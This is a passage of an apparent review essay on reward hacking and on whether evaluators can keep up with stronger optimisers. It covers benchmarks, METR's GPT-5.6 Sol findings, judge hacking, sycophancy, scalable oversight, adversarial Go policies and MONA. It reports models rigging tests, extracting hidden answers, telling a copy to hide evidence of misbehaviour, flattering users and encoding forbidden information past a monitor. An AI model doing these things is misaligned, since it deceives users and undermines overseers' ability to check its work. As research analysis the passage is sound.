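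Beigi and colleagues describe the effect of size as threshold-like because the smallest model neither understood the evaluator nor exploited it much. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but gradual rise. The comparison of the two larger models is also doubtful because they may differ in tuning as well as size. The 7-billion-parameter score of 0.62 matches the base model's score elsewhere in the paper, while the version tuned to follow instructions scored 0.74. The 14-billion-parameter model was tuned, so much of its lead may come from tuning. The smallest model may also have scored badly because it struggles to explain any program, even one that does not exploit the evaluator.

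### Stronger models that cheat more

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from incompetence by making honest success impossible. It changes the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw, so any agent that passed had cheated.

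GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered test. On tasks with two contradictory tests, it cheated 54% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. Some cheats were simple edits to the test file. In a more ingenious one, GPT-5 created a type of object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

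Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but their figures support this only loosely. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The eight models come from only three developers, so differences in training could create or hide a trend. Rates also varied greatly between tasks, with GPT-5 cheating only 2.9% of the time on LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test.

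The benchmark also counts cheating only when it succeeds. A weak model that tries to rig its code but makes a mistake scores the same as an honest one. This may help explain why models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, since code is easier to rig when the model understands it. A higher cheating rate can therefore reflect better programming as well as a greater willingness to cheat.

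Similar behaviour has made capability difficult to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests new AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts to cheat, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

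| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Some of the cheating might have been beyond a much weaker model. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

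METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But it judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best available models, so a lead in capability is unlikely to explain the higher rate. METR says prompts and task wording can also affect cheating rates. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

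### Training against language-model judges

A language model that grades answers resembles a reward model more than a test suite does, because its judgements are learned. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer.

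With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 68% to nearly 100% and accuracy fell to 9%. The policies could exploit the judges with simple errors. In one solution that even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

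Wang also trained both policies with a reward for correct answers. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but had no detectable effect on the smaller policy's. The larger policy's lack of improvement when trained with the judge was therefore due to the judge, but the smaller policy might not have improved under any reward in such a short run.

Policy size had no consistent effect. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took about 90 steps to halve the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers, and the smaller one took about 192. But both took between 45 and 50 steps to reduce that rate by 30%. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy took about 17 steps to reach the 30% reduction, and the larger one took about 23.

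These results show that the threshold in Beigi and colleagues' experiment cannot be general. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters can exploit a judge when this only requires plausible wrong answers, which small models produce constantly. But rigging a test suite requires specific working code that a small model may almost never write.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how much this starting frequency matters. Some judges mark a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. A policy can learn such a pattern only if it writes the pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the pattern's exposure as

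exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers sampled at each training step, p is the share of those answers that follow the pattern, and a is the judge's rate of accepting it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote one of 14 such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and training without any help never led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues then added the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning examples, with each pattern making up 0.3% to 4% of the examples. Exploitation followed in 12 of the 33 main runs with added patterns, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in six of these runs, and the policy's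 starting frequency alone did so in two.

Beigi and colleagues' smallest model may therefore have cheated rarely because it seldom produced a working exploit for training to reinforce, even if it could have learned one. Adding a few examples of the exploit to its training data would test this. If the explanation is right, the apparent size threshold depends as much on the training data as on the model, and a small model might cheat as larger ones do if its training data described the exploit.

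Exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' experiments occurred only on problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never occurred on problems that the policy solved five to seven times. GRPO explains the difference. In a group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives an advantage (the strength with which training reinforces it) of

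√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if the judge accepts six. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage when the policy rarely succeeds without it. A more capable policy solves more of the same problems, so the same exploit gets a smaller advantage.

Recent work also trains policies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model wrote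 longer answers with more claims, which met more of these criteria whether or not the rest of the answer was right.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the error in a judge's score into bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a policy trained on medical and science rubrics learned to satisfy its judge without writing better answers, and reduces this problem by omitting a random part of the rubric at each training step. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring eventually showed severe reward hacking, even with a KL penalty. These experiments show that policies exploit learned judges, but they do not isolate the effect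 of the policy's capability.

### A reward from ChatGPT users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and a learned signal caused the model to become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it because of this behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. New answers have no ratings during training, so the reward presumably relied on predictions from past ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can favour agreeable answers, and training on their ratings probably amplified that preference.

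OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI changed what training rewarded, and the behaviour followed. Its explanation does not include greater optimisation capability. The cause is uncertain, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. But if users reward flattery, even a perfect prediction of their ratings would have encouraged it, as with the labellers who favoured copied summaries.

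### Ability and disposition

The trend looks mixed because "capability" covers both the ability to do the task and the ability to find an exploit, and neither determines whether a model will use an exploit it has found. Suppose that a model first tries to solve a task honestly and considers cheating only if it fails. Its cheating rate is then

(1 − T) × F × D,

where T is the chance that it solves the task honestly, F is the chance that it finds a working exploit after failing, and D is the chance that it uses the exploit. The table gives invented values for three models with the same disposition, D.

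| Model | T | F | D | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Cheating on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% | 45% |

As capability increases, cheating first rises and then falls on ordinary tasks, but it keeps rising on impossible tasks, where T is zero. ImpossibleBench therefore tends to make stronger models look worse even when their disposition to cheat is the same. SpecBench tends to make them look better, because its gap depends mostly on whether an agent can do the task.

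In these terms, the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues reported look like jumps in F, whereas the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared probably had about the same F. Where errors are that easy to reach, getting better at finding them may not matter beyond a fairly low level of capability.

A model's tendency to cheat can change sharply while its ability stays the same. In one set of Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt replaced a looser one, though the choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a measure that works for one model may not work for another.

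Beigi and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can know about exploits without using them. They took the 14-billion-parameter model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and began rewarding it with the complete tests. Within 20 steps the hack rate fell to 6%, while its evaluator-knowledge score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate climbed to 25% in 22 steps, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. Training on the complete tests had reduced the model's use of the exploits without removing its knowledge of them. Similarly, in a comparison of model families, a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest knowledge score (0.82) but a lower hack rate than the other tuned models.

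The formula assumes that models cheat only after failing, which does not hold once training rewards cheating. During the 14-billion-parameter model's original training, its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12% as cheating spread. The model was replacing correct solutions with exploits, so its ability to do the task no longer kept it from cheating. F and D also cannot be separated for a simple policy, because it does not find an exploit and then choose whether to use it. Lyu and colleagues' p, which is how often the policy writes the exploit, combines the two.

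Developers also tend to give more capable models harder work, so T may not rise as the models improve. An agent that moves from 5,000-line programs to 50,000-line ones may fail as often as its predecessor but be much more likely to find an exploit when it fails. Whether it then cheats depends on D, which training can raise or lower. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In ImpossibleBench, however, the newer Claude models cheated less than their predecessor.

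A fall in the measured cheating rate is also hard to interpret, because a model may have learned to avoid detection, a possibility METR raises about future models. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models appear to behave much better.

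## The capability gap between optimiser and evaluator

Whether a cheat goes unnoticed depends on both the optimiser and the evaluator, so the risk of exploitation may depend on the capability gap between them.

One argument for this view is that the qualities people want in an output usually come together. For a weak summariser, the easiest way to score well on both accuracy and coverage is to write a good summary. A stronger one may be able to write text that the reward model scores as accurate and complete but that misleads the reader. So the more capable the optimiser, the smaller the errors a learned objective can safely contain. But progress in machine learning also makes learned objectives more accurate. Exploitation gets worse only if the tolerable error shrinks faster than the actual error, and this argument is no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

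### Whether the evaluator can keep up

Suppose developers train a planning system on scores from a supervisor, which predicts how people would judge each plan after careful study. The planner may eventually propose plans more complex and dangerous than any in its training, and the supervisor may judge them badly. But developers can train both as parts of one network, which learn from the same data. Anyone who expects the supervisor to fail in that case needs to explain why the planner's skill would extend to unfamiliar plans when the supervisor's would not.

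Tools could make the planner more capable than its supervisor, since a planner that keeps notes or uses a calculator can work out things that the network alone could not. However, the supervisor can read the same notes and give a low score to any plan that uses a tool in a risky way. The planner might also become part of a larger system of software and people whose overall behaviour nobody intended. But the supervisor's job is to judge plans by their consequences, including this one, so this is a problem only if the supervisor fails to foresee it.

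A narrower worry remains after these replies. The network may implicitly represent that a plan would do damage, and the planner may use that information while the supervisor's answers do not reflect it. Training can correct the supervisor only where people can find out the right answer. On plans people cannot check, the supervisor's mistakes go uncorrected, while the planner still receives scores and learns to raise them. Sharing a network gives both parts the same information but does not remove this difference in feedback.

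Experiments with learned objectives have given mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models withstood more optimisation, and when Rafailov and colleagues made each policy its own reward model, larger policies overoptimised less. Both results suggest that larger evaluators can offset stronger optimisation. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, larger policies declined sooner against one judge, as the gap view predicts, but not against another judge of the same size, so the difference in size cannot fully explain the decline.

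### A rating for each side

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how its success depends on the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which an attacker tries to defeat an evaluator, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If the evaluator's rating is E and the attacker's is A,

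P(evaluator wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((A − E)/400)].

An evaluator 400 points behind therefore wins 1/(1 + 10) of its games, or about 9%. One 200 points behind wins 24%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%. To lose only one game in 100,000, an evaluator would need to be about 2,000 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues model how ratings of skill at a particular game depend on general capability, which they measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until general capability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. For example, a toddler cannot play chess at all, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Game ratings followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where models wrote programs that took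 turns adding between one and four to a total and tried to reach 21 first.

On the straight part of the line, an evaluator with general rating g faces an attacker with general rating g + Δ. The evaluator's lead in the game is

E − A = c + (m_E − m_A)·g − m_A·Δ,

where m_E and m_A are the slopes for the evaluator and the attacker, and c is the evaluator's lead when both have a general rating of zero. If the slopes are equal, the middle term vanishes and only the gap Δ matters. If they differ, the result also depends on g, which is the absolute level of capability. The table shows the evaluator's chance of winning when c is zero and the general gap is 400 points.

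| Evaluator's slope | Attacker's slope | Evaluator at 0, attacker at 400 | Evaluator at 400, attacker at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 3% |

Engels and colleagues found that, in all four games, the optimiser's and evaluator's performance improved at different rates as models became more capable. A capability gap of the same size can therefore become safer or more dangerous as both improve.

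| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Side that gains more from general capability | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid discovery as the one killer among six players | Evaluator | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | Evaluator | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a deliberate flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Evaluator | 9.4% |

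The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain spans the whole gap. The chain works only if oversight succeeds at every step. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps from the fitted lines but did not run such chains. The success rate for Debate is hardly encouraging, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

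Extra steps help only if the game favours the evaluator when both sides are equally capable. Suppose both slopes are 1. If neither side has an advantage between equals, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time (24% of 24%). If the evaluator has a 400-point advantage between equals, one step across an 800-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while four steps of 200 points all succeed 33% of the time.

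In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the evaluator than those written by weaker ones. The steep slope for attackers in this game therefore reflects programming ability and is not evidence that stronger models are better at deception.

The researchers told the attackers to attack, and each attacker had one attempt per game. An optimiser in training has no such instructions but makes many attempts. If an evaluator catches 90% of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through. An evaluator's low failure rate in single games can therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform over a training run.

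### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Elo ratings cannot represent a player that beats a very strong opponent but loses to weak ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such a player for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

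By the Elo formula, this win rate puts the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have almost no chance against KataGo.

KataGo relies on a learned evaluator, a network that estimates the chance of winning from any position, which failed against the adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. However, KataGo is not a reward model, and the adversary was trained to win games, not to get a high score from KataGo.

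KataGo learned by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it, so self-play provides few games that would correct the error. The adversary trained only against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with older, weaker ones and moving to stronger ones that searched more. It could not read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It only had to learn to beat KataGo, not to play well against other opponents.

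General strength is an average over the positions that normally arise, whereas a specialised search can steer the game towards the positions that the evaluator evaluates least accurately. Once the adversary had found such positions, searching more than 600 steps per move did not improve its win rate further.

The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. It still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

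As with the null model that fooled language-model judges, this exploit took a lot of computing power to find but much less ability to use. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional player almost unbeatable.

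### Defending KataGo

An earlier adversary by Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game too soon. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found the ring attack.

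From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo used only 32 steps of search. After further training with about half the compute of its original training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a version that used 4,096 steps.

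Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Search steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
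| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same nine rounds | A long ring, found by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | A ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round experiment, each defended version soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was trained on, at 256 steps of search, but a slightly different ring was then enough to beat it. People find these variations no harder to defend against, but KataGo had not learned the general idea they share. Tseng and colleagues used a different type of network to test whether the usual architecture caused the weakness. The new program had the same weakness, so they consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out that another architecture would solve the problem.

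The defences did make exploitation harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against 512 steps of search but only 4% against 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. An attacker with little computing power might therefore fail. But the separately trained adversary had used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, so an attacker who could choose the conditions still needed relatively little.

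Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, or updating the defended program while the attacker is still searching. The Atari experiments support the second idea, since reward hacking persisted only after the reward model was frozen. Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but both teams chose Go partly because they expected it to favour the defender. The rules allow few kinds of attack, and training a program to win should encourage it to look for its opponent's best replies.

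### When both sides scale

The Go results do not show what happens when developers and attackers both have far more computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger language models are not consistently harder to attack unless they have had safety training. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied. But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it.

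A more capable evaluator is not automatically harder to exploit. Developers have to use some of the added capability for defence, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an example from image recognition. In 2022, a leading robust classifier correctly labelled 84% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier correctly labelled 91%. Ordinary classifiers had reached 84% four years earlier. If learned objectives involve a similar trade-off, a robust evaluator may lag several years behind the optimiser, even when one company builds both.

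### People as evaluators

People are also evaluators, and they generally know more than the small language models that researchers can afford to train. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback could nevertheless teach such models to mislead people. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The reward for answers came from reward models trained on human judgements, and the reward for programs came from two simple tests chosen to imitate the checks people had used in a pilot study.

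The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge answers from before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
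| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model for this task, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given a 50% error rate.

The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but its inventions were more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests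 that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The models were not more capable than their evaluators in any general sense, but the readers were short of time. They had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. An evaluator's effective capability depends on its budget as much as an optimiser's does, so a much weaker system can mislead a person who is too busy to check. Wen and colleagues did not test how more able evaluators would change the results. The programming result is also less certain than the others because it rests on ten students (p = 0.049).

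Training on human judgements has since caused problems in deployed models, as in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. Researchers have also looked for ways to help people judge better. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the model's advice, so that flattering but bad advice would lose its appeal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when a debate between two AI systems remains reliable even if one makes arguments too convoluted for anyone to find the flaw.

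### Keeping plans within what the evaluator can judge

Developers can also try to stop the optimiser from learning strategies that the evaluator does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps:

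r_i + E[γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …],

where γ sets how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later evaluation easier to fool, training reinforces it. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

r_i + approval_i.

The overseer gives an action high approval if they expect it to be useful later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. If an action secretly prepares a later exploit, the exploit's success does not increase the approval for that action.

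In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good tests, although both methods used the same rewards.

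In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described one Welsh applicant's balance of income and expenses as a strength, but warned that the same figures left an otherwise identical English applicant with very little disposable income. With MONA training, the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

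MONA requires the overseer to judge actions without seeing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a simulation of the resulting loan decision, the model again learned to encode nationality. This finding conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to show evaluators simulated outcomes. Those outcomes help an evaluator recognise flattery, but they can also reward an agent for manipulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to judge actions by foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

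The drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Developers can reduce this limitation by improving the overseer, for instance by researching a single approval for weeks, since training does not need an immediate answer. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

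MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. The programming model could still copy the expected answers from its tests into its code, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The agent has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA therefore reduces the ways an optimiser can use its capability advantage, but the evaluator still has to be good enough to judge each step.

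### Training schemes that are sensitive to the gap

An optimiser's lead in capability over its evaluator is dangerous only if something pushes the optimiser to use it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five approaches on the size of this lead and the pressure to use it. The "main system" is the model that developers want to train, and a "helper" is any model that helps to train or check it. The ratings are subjective and date from 2023.

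| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

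Approaches that use the helper's score as the training signal carry the highest risk. Training then pushes the optimiser towards every error that raises the score, so any increase in the optimiser's ability matters. Debate and similar methods are meant to make the helper harder to fool, but they leave this incentive in place. MONA reduces the incentive only for exploits that take more than one step.

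A system that imitates a fixed set of examples has no incentive to fool an evaluator. Its worst comparable failure is copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless, but its performance stops at about the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification aims to exceed that level. A model trained by imitation sends questions to copies of itself, and a new model is then trained on the combined answers. Such a model would be very capable of exploiting its copies, because it would have good information about their weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. If a copy does give a bad answer, the error can spread to all the answers that depend on it.

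Auditing tools look for problems in a finished model and do not normally provide a training signal. The main system also has few chances to learn by trial and error how the tools work. But developers reintroduce some selection pressure if they use the results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Developers who keep retraining until a model passes are in effect using best-of-n sampling against the audit. If a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independently trained flawed models passes is about 40%.

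## Does the argument apply to an agent's own learned values?

An auditor, a reward model and a human judge are all separate from the system whose outputs they score. An agent that plans also needs an evaluator of its own to compare its options before it acts. The agent's values are whatever decides that comparison. If they came from training, they are a learned objective and are probably wrong in places. When the agent plans, it optimises for these values, so it may seek out plans that they overrate.

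Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some error is unavoidable in realistic conditions, however well developers specify the objective. A model may be unable to represent the objective exactly, it learns from limited data, and its training may stop short of the best available fit. Their argument supports the error premise, but it does not show that planning will reach the errors or that the errors will do much harm.

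### Goodhart's curse

The main statement of the worry is *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term by combining Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse affects anyone who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be too high. Large overestimates are most likely for actions whose value is hard to estimate.

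In the entry's example, an agent picks whichever of ten actions it estimates to be worth the most. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent picks a bad action about 90% of the time and loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random would lose $5 on average. With just one action of each kind, the agent picks the bad one 38% of the time and loses about $1.50 on average, which is still better than choosing at random.

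This agent does worse than chance when it considers ten actions instead of two, because the bad actions have much larger errors than the good ones.

An agent that knows how noisy its estimates are can avoid the mistake. Suppose it treats the value of an action as normally distributed with a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, which matches the ten actions. It should then reduce a noisy estimate of $200 to about −$0.50, but an accurate estimate of $12 only to $11.70. If it mistakes a noisy estimate for an accurate one, however, it will still overrate that action. In his entry, Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find such mistakes.

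The Arbital entry then applies the argument to values. People have true values, V, and training gives an AI system a utility function, U, which scores outcomes and approximates V. An agent that searches for very high U will tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V, even though it is not aiming for that gap. The entry predicts that this will get worse as the agent becomes more powerful, because a wider search can find smaller flaws in U.

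Developers could instead have the agent treat U as an uncertain estimate and improve it with evidence. Yudkowsky replies that the agent would then be estimating some formal target, T, which the developers would also have to define. As the agent learns more, U gets closer to T, so greater capability removes some errors, but it doesn't correct the differences between T and V.

In the entry's example, developers define human values by reference to the human brain. An early system knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about its target. A later system scans a brain and concludes that, under the definition, it should give everyone heroin. It ignores people who shout "stop" because it has nothing left to learn from them about its target. The later system is dangerous because it knows more, even if it searches no harder than before.

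### The conditions for the curse

According to Arbital's entry, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. It notes that choosing the highest score remains the best strategy when value and error are both normally distributed. Thomas and Kwa's later results on heavy and light tails cover some other cases.

Another example in the entry is an agent that learned to value smiles as a sign of happiness. Its highest-scoring outcome might be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, with nobody there to be happy. Making people happy would also produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one in 10^30 of the number physically possible. A weak optimiser that looks for more smiles in a world like the present one could therefore do some good. To cause the disaster, an agent must be able to build the microscopic faces and discover that they score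 higher.

The entry tentatively suggests that the learned score has many peaks, including the best outcome for people, but that the highest peak is elsewhere and has little value. A reader's comment on the entry adds that the curse may need many adjustable inputs, as adversarial examples in classifiers do. With only one thing to adjust, an agent has little room to raise the score without also raising what the score measures. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth also discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, and sees the answer as a problem for applying decision theory.

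In his entry, Yudkowsky considers two ways to reduce the danger. An agent could optimise only mildly, as a quantilizer does, or stay close to plans that people have already approved. He warns that a search might exploit a loophole in the definition of "mild" or "close".

### Learning values as well as faces

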